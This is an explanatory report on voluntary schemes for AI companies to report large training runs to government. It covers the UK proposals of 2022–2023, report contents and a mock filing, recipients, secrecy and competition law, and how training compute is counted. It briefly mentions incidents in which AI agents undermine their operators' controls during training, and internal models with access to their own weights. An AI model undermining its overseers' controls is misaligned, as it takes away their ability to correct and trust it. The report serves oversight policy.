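# Voluntary pilot schemes for reporting AI training runs

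## What is a voluntary reporting pilot for training runs, and where did the idea come from?

A voluntary reporting pilot for AI training runs is a time-limited scheme in which AI companies agree, without any legal duty, to tell a public body when they train very large AI systems. A participating company files a training run report for each such run and updates it as the run proceeds, so the government learns what developers are building while they are still building it. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues proposed the idea to the British government in 2023, in one sentence of their four-page paper *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. The proposal draws on some technical background and about a year of earlier argument.

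### Training runs, compute and FLOP

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which use very large collections of numbers, known as weights or parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In a training run, a computer sets these weights by repeatedly running the network on a huge quantity of text, images or other data, measuring how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The training run for Google's language model PaLM took more than 64 days on thousands of chips. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, reported that renting the same computing power would have cost $9 million to $23 million.

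Developers then usually refine the model with further training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that people or automatic checks rate as good. These later stages also set the weights by computation, so they count as part of the training run. Using the model afterwards, for example to answer questions or write code, is called "inference", and a training run report does not cover it.

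"Compute" means the computing power that training and inference consume, or the chips that supply it. The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. What matters is the total over the whole run. Roughly:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations each chip performs per second × seconds of running

Anyone drafting a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a company should report, has to be clear about whether it measures a total number of operations (FLOP) or a speed, because "flops" is used for both. The glossary of the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) defines "flops" as operations per second. A leading smartphone of the time managed about 10¹² operations per second, and the American supercomputer Frontier about 10¹⁸. At Frontier's speed,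 a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years. Elsewhere, the review puts the largest training runs at "millions of exaflops", meaning a total of 10²⁴ FLOP or more.

### Why compute, of all things

Besides compute, a government might watch the data, algorithms and skilled people that go into AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for choosing compute. Four of the five people behind the 2023 proposal co-wrote this paper, so it develops their position and is not an independent check.

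Part of the case for reporting compute is that models tend to become more capable as developers use more of it in training. Heim and Anderljung reported that the compute used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months, growing 55 million-fold in twelve years. Every system to set a new record for training compute since 2016 had come from a private laboratory. Compute is only loosely related to capability and is only a rough sign of risk, but in 2022 officials had little else they could measure before a model existed. Heim and Anderljung noted, for example, that there was no agreed measure of data quality.

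The rest of the case is practical. Chips are physical objects that people can count, and their specifications state how many operations per second each can perform. Talent is harder to measure. Chips are also hard to duplicate, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. While one company is using a chip, another cannot use it, and whoever holds the chip can exclude other users.

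The supply chain for compute is also concentrated in a few companies. According to figures collected by Sastry and colleagues, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 per cent of the 2020 contract market for making the most advanced classes of chip. The Dutch company ASML made all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to manufacture them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the rental of computing power outside China. These figures date from 2020 to 2023 and will have changed since. Sastry and colleagues rated compute "high" for how easily outsiders can detect, restrict and quantify it, and for how concentrated its supply is. They rated no other input to AI above "medium" on any of the four.

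None of this lets a government see a training run, though. Large data centres are hard to hide, since they can cost billions of dollars and, by one estimate, there were about 140 above 100 megawatts worldwide in 2023. But a satellite picture does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model, serving an old one to customers or doing something unrelated to AI. Somebody inside has to report that. In practice, governments mostly heard of new models when the public did, and sometimes learned little even then. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives the example of GPT-4, whose technical report left out the training compute, the model's size and the hardware. OpenAI cited competition and safety. The institute accepted that a company can have good reasons to withhold such details, but objected to leaving the decision entirely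 to the company.

### The two submissions of 2022

The British government gave researchers an opportunity when it commissioned a review of the country's computing needs. It published the page for its *Future of compute review* (2022) on 13 June 2022, and a call for evidence followed. Most of the questions were about supply (who needed compute, how much, and who should pay), but one was about the risks of the increasingly widespread use of compute and how best to mitigate them.

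Two submissions addressed that question in ways relevant to reporting. The first was Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues' *Future of compute review* (2022). Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote it with Katherine Collins, also at Cambridge, and Jack Clark and Jared Mueller of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Two employees of a company that would have had to report therefore helped write the first version of the idea. Whittlestone and Clark had also published a 2021 paper on why and how governments should monitor AI development.

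Their submission recommended more compute for universities, and also recommended that the review consider how the government could monitor and govern the use of compute in AI development generally. They argued that the government lacked information about potential harms and tools for preventing them, and that compute could help with both. The abstract of *Future of compute review* describes a "tiered" approach to "compute-indexed" monitoring, in which the amount of compute in a project would determine how closely the government looks at it. The group argued that this would support the government's declared "pro-innovation" policy, since a small project would sit in a low tier.

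The second submission, dated 5 August 2022, came from Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford. It also proposed tiers, but attached them to a public compute fund, if the UK chose to create one. The more subsidised compute a research project received, the more review of its safety practices it would have to accept. A government can easily impose that condition on projects it subsidises, but it has no such leverage over companies that train on chips they own or rent, which is where the record-setting runs were happening. Heim and Anderljung also predicted that the size of a training run could become an important factor in how much regulation a system attracts, but they did not ask companies to report their private runs.

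### The review, and the reply to it

The review appeared on 6 March 2023. An expert panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, made ten recommendations, including a far larger national supercomputer and an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 top-grade AI chips. The panel was concerned that Britain had too little compute, with 1.3 per cent of global capacity as of November 2022.

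The review says little about governance. One paragraph acknowledges that compute-intensive AI poses "novel risks" and suggests that the government may wish to consider ethics and safety oversight of the research. It also mentions support for research into technical ways to monitor and verify the compute used to train advanced systems, which was close to the proposals in the 2022 submissions. However, the "action required" at the end of the passage covers chips, datasets and skilled staff but not monitoring.

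Whittlestone and Avin replied together with Heim, Anderljung and Girish Sastry, a researcher at OpenAI. They called the review a missed opportunity and complained that its one short paragraph on risk made no practical recommendation. The Centre for the Governance of AI published the reply with a note that the views in it were not the Centre's. Whittlestone and her colleagues recommended exploring ways to govern high-risk uses of compute, and they listed four. Two repeated proposals from the earlier submissions, for tiered access to the public AI Research Resource and for academic access to large models that companies had already trained. Another would require compute providers to know who their largest customers are, as banks must.

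The remaining idea was to require AI companies to report training runs above "a certain (very high) threshold", or possibly, at some future date, to apply for a licence for them. For the details, Whittlestone and colleagues referred readers back to the monitoring recommendation in the 2022 submission that Anthropic's staff had co-written. They wrote that a first step could be a voluntary pilot with companies "particularly committed to responsible development, of which we believe there would be ...".

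The proposal's main verb is "requiring", so the voluntary pilot is meant as a first step towards compulsory reporting. Licensing, the possible third stage, is different in kind because it would give a government the power to refuse, not just information. Critics have long objected that licensing raises barriers to competition and invites the largest firms to capture the regulator. The five did not commit themselves to it, describing it only as "possibly in the future".

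The proposal does not give a number for the threshold, name a body to receive the reports, or say what a report should contain or how long the pilot should last. A separate, more detailed design from 2023 addresses those questions. The proposal does stress that the scheme would affect very little work, because the threshold would be very high and nearly all AI research and all other scientific computing would fall below it.

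In 2023, the evidence for their belief that several companies would join was suggestive at best. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. The five quoted this statement, but he did not specify a threshold, a date or a recipient in it. Anthropic and OpenAI employees had put their names to one or other of the papers, but this did not commit their employers.

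### Reporting a run is not testing a model

Much of what happened next in Britain concerned testing models, which is often confused with reporting training runs. A training run report describes an activity, so a company can file it before training starts, when there is no model to examine. It can consist of a few facts, such as the planned compute, the location and the dates. Testing requires a working model. Testers give it tasks or try to provoke it into harmful behaviour (a practice known as red-teaming) and find out what it can do, which they cannot learn from a FLOP figure.

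Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the US government of ongoing or planned training of models above 10²⁶ operations. It separately required them to share the results of red-team safety tests. A company could have reported a training run months before it had any test results to share. As of February 2024, no publicly known model had reached the threshold, according to Sastry and colleagues.

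Reporting and testing also each catch things that the other misses. If a government tests models only when companies are about to release them, it never sees a model that a company keeps for internal use. Sastry and colleagues thought that some risks could be worse with such a model, because it may have easier access to private code and even its own weights. With a report on the training run, the government would at least have known that the model was coming. Conversely, a small specialised model with a dangerous ability could stay below any very high compute threshold for reporting, and only a test would reveal the ability.

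### What became of the proposal in Britain

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the government early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. The promise was voluntary and came from the kind of company that Whittlestone and colleagues had in mind. But it covered only access to models, so a company could keep it in full without mentioning a training run that was under way.

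A month later, the Ada Lovelace Institute made a proposal closer to the original idea. It urged the government to start small, focused pilot projects immediately, such as asking AI laboratories to report voluntarily when they begin large-scale training runs of new models. The institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* recommends both investment in pilot projects and mandatory reporting by developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built.

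The government's own next step, in October 2023, was to issue guidance on safety practices for the leading AI companies, which covered model reporting. Several companies set out their policies in writing. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023), which the company also sent as a letter dated 5 October, has nine headings, one for each area in which the government had asked for information. They include "Red teaming and model evaluations" and "Model reporting and information sharing", so the government treated testing and reporting separately. None of the headings mentions compute or training runs. Notice of a run could fit under model reporting, but a company that describes its policies in a letter has not agreed to file a report each time it passes a threshold.

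In November Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit and launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that came to work mainly on testing models. The UK Government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, written when he later took a post at Anthropic, says the summit led to commitments on international cooperation, safety governance and risk management.

No public announcement of a British compute-reporting pilot, from 2023 or later, has come to light. There could still have been one, because a company could have told officials about its training runs in confidence. But secrecy would have been an odd way to carry out this proposal, which the five researchers had recommended partly as a chance for the UK to show other countries how to govern compute.

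## What would a company report, when and to whom?

*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, which Whittlestone wrote with Nikhil Mulani, contains the most detailed design for such a pilot. It appeared in June 2023, in the same week as the promise of early access to models, and drew on interviews with policy researchers, British officials and staff at leading AI companies. Mulani and Whittlestone doubted that early access alone would give the government enough warning, because officials would get to try a model only shortly before its release. They proposed that companies also file a training run report, and start filing it before the run begins.

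### The 2023 design

A training run report has two parts. The first covers compute: how many FLOP the run takes, how long it lasts, how many chips the company uses, what type they are, how they are networked, where they are, and who provides them. The company already has this information, since it must plan and budget for compute before the run starts.

The other part covers capability evaluations, the tests that show what a model can do. The company describes the model's intended uses and lists every evaluation it has run, with the results, including tests for dangerous abilities such as attacking computer systems, designing weapons or "self-proliferation" (a model copying itself onto other machines). It also describes who took part in the testing, how large the effort was and what safeguards were in place. The company runs the evaluations and reports them to the government, which Mulani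 and Whittlestone thought lacked the capacity or expertise to run some of them itself.

Only the few models above some level of compute or general-purpose capability would qualify. The design gives no figure for either. Companies can't test a model's capability before training it, so in practice a compute threshold would have to determine who files a report at that stage.

Companies would file increasingly complete versions of the report before training, during training, before deployment and after it. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted at least one month's notice before training and another month before deployment, though only "if possible". The first version can include little more than forecasts of the model's capabilities. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the guidance the UK government issued that October, suggests that a company make these forecasts by testing earlier or smaller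 models and seeing how their abilities change with size, then state which dangerous capabilities it expects from the full run. Unlike the pilot design, the guidance also asks the company to justify why the run does not pose an unacceptable risk. Officials will presumably find some of these justifications unconvincing, but under a voluntary scheme they can do nothing further.

If notice is tied to deployment, a company that uses a new model only internally has no release date, so the second month of notice never begins. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that companies increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate their own AI research. They suggest that companies report benchmark scores for such models at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A pilot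 could adopt the same schedule or count the first internal use as deployment.

A pilot today would also need a rule for reporting incidents, because they can happen between milestones and the 2023 design has only "periodic" updates during training. In October 2026 three American agencies, responsible for technical standards, electronic intelligence and civilian cyber defence, issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents undermine their operators' controls during training or evaluation. The recommended steps include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

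Mulani and Whittlestone proposed that the reports go to a team of three, made up of a policy manager and two subject-matter experts, possibly on secondment from other organisations. The team would deal with the companies, analyse the reports and send recommendations to standards bodies, regulators and security advisers. If five companies each trained two qualifying models a year and filed four versions of the report for each model, the team would receive 40 filings a year, or about one every nine days. That would stretch three people, because the evaluation results in each filing take time to read, though the compute part is quick.

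Industry tends to describe looser arrangements. The *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, says that voluntary exchange with government may be "informal, ongoing, and shaped by mutual agreement". People may well speak more frankly in a briefing than on a form. But officials cannot easily compare one company's briefing with another's, and a company that leaves something out has not broken any agreement. Loose wording causes a similar problem in companies' written safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's promise to share information with governments and other companies at 50 per cent, because phrases such as "may" and "aim to" make it vague.

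### Two later lists

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, sort information by who should receive it. Under their framework, information about development, including current and upcoming training runs, goes only to government. Information about risks and safeguards, such as test results and near misses, also goes to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. This reciprocity gives companies a reason to join and prevents free-riding. Companies never have to show rivals their training plans.

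Kolt and colleagues' list for a training run is longer than the one in the 2023 pilot design. It includes the model's architecture, how the company collected and filtered its data, and its training objectives and techniques. That is a lot to ask of a company that can leave the scheme at any time. If its account of those techniques leaked, it could help a rival build the model, whereas a leaked FLOP figure would give the rival some idea of the company's spending. The shorter 2023 list looks more realistic for a pilot. It is also more definite about timing, whereas Kolt and colleagues left open whether a number of days or a level of capability should trigger a report.

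Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, concentrated on the period before the run. He started from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies agreed to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training", to be open about how they do so, and to share details too sensitive for publication with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, turned this into eight items:

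- the expected start and end dates of training;
- the expected compute, in FLOP;
- a description of the training data;
- the expected capability level, and whether it approaches a risk threshold;
- how the company will watch for surprises during training;
- the location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster;
- the security measures;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

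The 2023 form doesn't cover calendar dates or a description of the data, but both are useful. Outside testers can use the dates to plan when to be free. If the data includes a lot of biological sequences, officials have a reason to ask about biological risks well before anyone has a test score. The items also overlap on purpose. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. The dates, compute, data and expected capability should therefore be roughly consistent, and officials can ask why if they aren't.

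Belfield settles the easier questions about what should be public. A company can publish whether it considers its security sufficient and give the details only to government. It can also name its testers publicly, as companies often do after training anyway. He says the commercial objection to publishing the dates, the FLOP figure and the data must be weighed against the public benefit, but he doesn't say which should prevail. Unfortunately, these are the items that matter most to rivals. He is more confident about making the location public, because he expects the largest clusters to make economic sense only for training, so outsiders could guess where a run is happening. This holds only if companies don't also use their largest clusters to serve customers.

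### A mock report

Suppose a company plans to train a model on 20,000 chips in a rented data centre. It expects all stages of training to take 23 days and has booked the chips for 26. The company and all the figures below are invented. Most of the fields come from Mulani and Whittlestone. The training dates, the data and the advance details about testers follow Belfield, and the planned maximum follows the UK government guidance.

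| Field | First filing, 1 March | Mid-run update, 13 April | Final filing, 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dates | 1 to 23 April, expected | 1 to 26 April, revised | 1 to 26 April, actual |
| Training compute | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP expected, 1.8 × 10²⁵ at most | 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the first 12 days; 1.8 × 10²⁵ now expected in total | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 11.0 million expected | 5.8 million so far | 12.5 million |
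| Chips | 20,000 Nvidia H100s in one network | No change | No change |
| Site and provider | Address in South Wales; name of the compute provider | No change | No change |
| Training data | Web text, books and computer code; no biological sequences | Three extra days of training on code | Full description by type of source |
| Intended use | General office assistant | No change | Office assistant and programming tool |
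| Hacking exercises solved | 30 per cent, forecast from smaller models | 41 per cent, measured on the partly trained model | 52 per cent without safeguards, 4 per cent with them |
| Other evaluations | Plan for nine | Two complete | Nine complete, with results |
| Testers | Eight staff; an outside firm booked for two weeks | Outside firm now booked for five weeks | Who tested, for how long and with what access |
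| Release | July | July | 1 July |

Over the three filings, the compute entry changes from a forecast to a running total and then to a final figure. The final figure is an eighth higher than the first estimate because the company used the three spare days. The company has misreported nothing, and it had also given a maximum, so the increase should not surprise the recipients. Officials can check the running total by simple proportion: 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days comes to about 1.8 × 10²⁵ in 26. How the company counts FLOP is a separate question.

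The hacking row shows why the mid-run update is useful. By 13 April the partly trained model is already better at hacking than the finished model was forecast to be, and the company has just decided to train it on more code, which may well improve its hacking further. An official could call the company to ask about this while the run still has two weeks to go, though the company would be free to carry on. If the company filed only after training, the official would learn of the problem on 1 June, seven weeks later.

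Four months pass between the first filing and the release. The current American arrangement gives the government less warning. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Developers can also consult the government about models still under development, but the order sets no date for this. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing from a Washington lobbying firm, acknowledges that some may disagree with the length of the 30-day window but calls the framework a workable starting point.

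But in this example, the month's notice before training is longer than the run itself. A company that wanted to start quickly, perhaps because chips had become available, would have to leave them idle or file late. This is presumably why the 2023 design includes the words "if possible". After release, the company would file once more, and the officials could compare its forecasts with what happened.

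### A ministry, a technical institute or an independent body

Mulani and Whittlestone thought the natural recipient was the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then part of the British government's science ministry. They also mentioned the government's Foundation Models Taskforce and a more independent body similar to the information-sharing partnership at the National Cyber Security Centre. The Office has since merged into the ministry. The taskforce grew into the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

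Kolt and colleagues list four things a government recipient needs: the ability to protect secrets, the technical competence to understand the reports, the resources and legal authority to act on them, and independence. No British candidate has all four. A ministry can change policy, but it has fewer people who can interpret an evaluation, and it may also be seeking investment from the same companies. The AI Security Institute has the technical staff, and according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, companies use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. But it relies on companies for access to their models, so it could find it hard to challenge one that files late. A new independent body would have less reason to please anyone, but staffing and securing it would be a lot of work for a pilot. The institute looks like the best choice for a trial, provided it is required to pass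 its conclusions to a ministry that can act on them.

Mulani and Whittlestone wanted a single body to receive reports, partly to spare companies from answering the same questions several times. The UK government guidance allows for companies to send some security details straight to the security agencies, which are better at protecting them. That makes sense for details of a data centre's defences, but outsiders can question security agencies less than any other part of government.

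Under the White House order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the American framework covers, using a classified process for testing their cyber capabilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the government had finalised the framework by early August but had still not published it. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", but outsiders have no way to judge whether it was.

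A reporting pilot would need very little secrecy. The government could publish the blank form, the threshold, the names of the participating companies and a yearly count of filings without exposing any company's plans. Journalists and members of parliament would then know what officials had asked for, and could notice if a company trained a large model in a year when nobody filed.

### Access limits and freedom of information

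Mulani and Whittlestone recommended that only a small group of highly trusted staff see the unredacted reports. They also wanted officials and companies to agree a protocol for passing information on, similar to the Traffic Light Protocol used in cybersecurity, in which the sender labels each piece of information with a colour. Only the named recipients may see red information. They may share amber information with colleagues in their organisation who need it, and green information with a wider professional community. Anyone may see information labelled clear. In the mock report, the address of the data centre might be red and the FLOP figure amber. Later, software could enforce the labels, so that an official in another department could query the data without opening the whole report.

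A pilot that borrows outside experts on secondment has to consider where they will work next, because they will remember the company plans they have read. The White House order's conditions for access to models include protection against insider risk, confidentiality and limits on use. A British pilot could require its staff to wait before joining an AI company, although that would make it harder to recruit them.

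When few people have access to the reports, hardly anyone can check the officials' work. If three officials misread an evaluation, or read it correctly and their minister ignores them, nobody else will know. Mulani and Whittlestone would let academics and other outside organisations comment on the team's policy recommendations. That helps, but these outsiders would not see the evidence behind the recommendations. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could see it, though this would add a few more people who might leak.

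British public bodies have to answer freedom of information requests, so a company's wish for secrecy does not by itself keep its reports private. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 has two relevant exemptions. One protects information that a body received in confidence, if releasing it would be a breach for which someone could sue. The other protects trade secrets and commercial interests, but officials must then weigh the harm against the public interest in disclosure. A company would probably rely on the first, so the pilot's terms should state which fields it supplies in confidence. The choice of recipient also matters, because the Act does not cover GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the National Cyber Security Centre, and the public would have almost no access to reports held there.

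An exemption for a whole report would hide harmless facts along with the sensitive ones. This matters if, as the Partnership on AI argues in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), private disclosure alone cannot create the trust and accountability that public disclosure does. The nonprofit coalition reviewed public reporting by 13 organisations and warned that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly direct information into private channels.

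Much of the conflict goes away with time. Charnock and colleagues note that news of a pre-training run is commercially sensitive because it could reach competitors well before the release. They suggest giving some details about a model to auditors and regulators first, and to the public after a short delay. A pilot could do the same with training runs. In the mock report, the start date and the FLOP figure are valuable to a rival in March but much less so in July, when the model is on sale. The government could publish them then and withhold only the address and the security details. Companies may still object to publishing the FLOP figure because it hints at their costs, but the objection is weaker by then. The public would still get a record of the run, but no advance warning.

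### Rivals and competition law

If a company learned on 1 March that a rival planned to release a model in July, it might bring forward its own release, perhaps by cutting down on testing. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep their plans from each other. They also have a legal reason. Competitors who exchange future plans can break competition law even if they never agree on a price, because each can then adjust its behaviour to what the others plan to do.

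Belfield argues that a company avoids the antitrust problem if it gives the information to the government or the public, instead of privately to a group of competitors. This seems right for government, as long as the government doesn't pass the information on. Publication is a little less safe than he suggests. In 2016 the European Commission obtained binding commitments from a group of container shipping lines because it was concerned that their public announcements of future price increases helped them coordinate. One company announcing a training date is very different from that. Several companies using a pilot to announce when they will slow down would be more similar, and they would want legal advice first.

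The UK government guidance suggests that officials could share commercially sensitive information with industry in aggregated or anonymised form, and it warns against giving some firms privileged access. Aggregation hides very little when few companies report. If only two companies report and the government publishes their total compute, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. With three, each learns the sum of the other two. Kolt and colleagues note that readers may also recognise the developer behind an anonymous report from the evaluations it ran. A pilot with three or four participants should probably share nothing about upcoming runs with industry.

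The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum that lets companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, tell each other about dangers. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. These narrow categories do not include training schedules, although the institute found it unclear exactly how companies use the agreement.

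Reports kept from a company's rivals must also be kept from the public, because competitors can read anything published. Belfield points out that schools, job centres and retraining providers could use advance notice of a powerful model. They would have to rely on officials for a general warning, without the facts behind it.

### Investors

Shareholders in some AI developers would want to see these reports as much as any rival would. Google and Meta have been publicly traded for years. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was postponing the pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January at the earliest.

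If Anthropic had been reporting under a pilot, its first filing would have arrived in October with a November start date. It would then have had to correct the date, and if it did so promptly, officials might have known about the delay before investors. That would normally be lawful in itself. Regulation FD, the American rule against selective disclosure, is aimed at tips to market professionals and to shareholders who are likely to trade, and it doesn't cover a confidential filing with a government body. But someone on the receiving team might buy or sell shares because of the filing, or tell a friend who does. The pilot would need to record everyone who had read each filing and ban them from trading in the companies concerned.

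If a company is publicly listed, an official could not casually brief a few members of parliament or a friendly academic about an unannounced run, since the information might move the share price. The government would have to publish it to everyone at once or keep it to the cleared group. A cautious company might also delay an update until it was ready to tell the market, so the terms should require it to file corrections without waiting for a public announcement.

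### Promises not to use a report against the company

Mulani and Whittlestone worried that if companies had to report every evaluation, they might skip tests for danger to avoid reporting bad results. They suggested specific assurances about how the government may use the information, and thought that protection from legal liability could "conceivably" be worthwhile. Kolt and colleagues shared the concern and proposed safe harbours, legal provisions that protect a company from liability arising from its participation. They modelled these on environmental and financial regulation.

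However, they put the safe harbours under compulsory reporting, because full protection requires legislation. Without it, a minister can promise that the pilot team will not hand reports to enforcement officials, but not that a court will never order the government or the company to produce one, or that nobody will sue. A voluntary pilot can therefore offer less protection than the companies might want, and its terms should make this clear.

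A promise not to use the reports themselves in enforcement should be enough for a pilot, with an exception for deliberately false reports. Suppose the company in the mock report releases its model in July, the safeguards fail, and criminals use the model to break into a hospital's computers. The update of 13 April would be good evidence that the company knew about the hacking ability early on. Excluding that document would make the case against the company harder, but investigators could still look for the same facts in the company's own files. Immunity for everything the report mentions would be far worse, because a company could protect itself from the consequences of a danger just by writing it down.

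There are also ways to hold companies to their commitments. Kolt and colleagues suggest a kind of bond: developers pay money in advance and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. Making the commitments public could help too. In September 2026 several American companies signed a voluntary commitment on internal controls and external audits. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, repeats the suggestion that public commitments of this kind could allow the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, to punish companies that break them. The same reasoning might apply to a company that publicly joined a reporting pilot and then hid a run. If the government agreed to keep the list of participants secret, it would lose this option, because a secret promise can hardly mislead the public.

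## How is the compute of a training run counted?

The company in the mock report gave the final size of its run as 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It has to estimate this number from either the model's design or the time its chips spent working. It also has to decide which computations belong to the run, and this causes most of the difficulty. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large general dataset.

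Several bodies have tried to supply a standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute gives the leading developers' view in a few short principles. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies European law's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) advised the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which published the study as its four authors' own opinion. One of them, Lennart Heim, helped write the 2023 pilot proposal.

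### Counting from the model

A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer makes a forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, which is another four. The total is therefore roughly:

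C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters that are active for each token, and D is the number of tokens. If the model reads the same text several times, its tokens count each time. The company in the mock report has a model with 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters and trains it on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The three extra days of code account for about 1.7 × 10¹² of those tokens.

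The word "active" matters because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. If the model in the example had 10¹² parameters and used a fifth of them for each token, a company that put the full number into the formula would report 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the correct figure. Erben and colleagues specify active parameters. The European Commission's formula uses the total number, but the Commission offers it only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

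The formula also leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the others in a text. This compute grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues compared the simple formula with a detailed calculation for the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 6 per cent apart. This difference is acceptable for most purposes, but it is just outside the 5 per cent that the Frontier Model Forum allows for approximations.

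### Counting from the chips

The other method needs no knowledge of the model. It takes the rough product of chips, speed and time and corrects it for utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve:

C = K × H × U × T

K is the number of chips, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, U the utilisation and T the length of the run in seconds. The mock run uses 20,000 chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 per cent utilisation, for 26 days, or 2,246,400 seconds:

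20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,246,400 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the number of chips changes during the run, the European Commission has the company calculate the compute for each period separately and add up the results. If the company mixes types of chip, it averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type.

Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. Chips are idle much of the time because data is still arriving from memory or an earlier calculation hasn't finished. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum describes this method as chip-days multiplied by peak speed and doesn't mention utilisation. A company that followed that description exactly would report 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the mock run.

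To save memory, developers often throw away intermediate results during the forward pass and compute them again for the backward pass. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the mock run comes to 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both leave out this repeated work because it doesn't make the model better. So the company's utilisation figure has to be the share of peak speed that goes into useful operations, which is lower than the share of time the chips are busy.

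### The day the run passes 10²⁵

At 40 per cent utilisation the mock run performs about 6.9 × 10²³ operations a day. It passes 10²⁵ FLOP after 14.5 days, on 15 April, two days after the mid-run update. A different utilisation moves the date considerably:

| Utilisation | FLOP per day | Passes 10²⁵ | Total after 26 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 3.5 × 10²³ | Never | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 per cent | 5.2 × 10²³ | 20 April | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
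| 40 per cent | 6.9 × 10²³ | 15 April | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 50 per cent | 8.6 × 10²³ | 12 April | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 60 per cent | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 10 April | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

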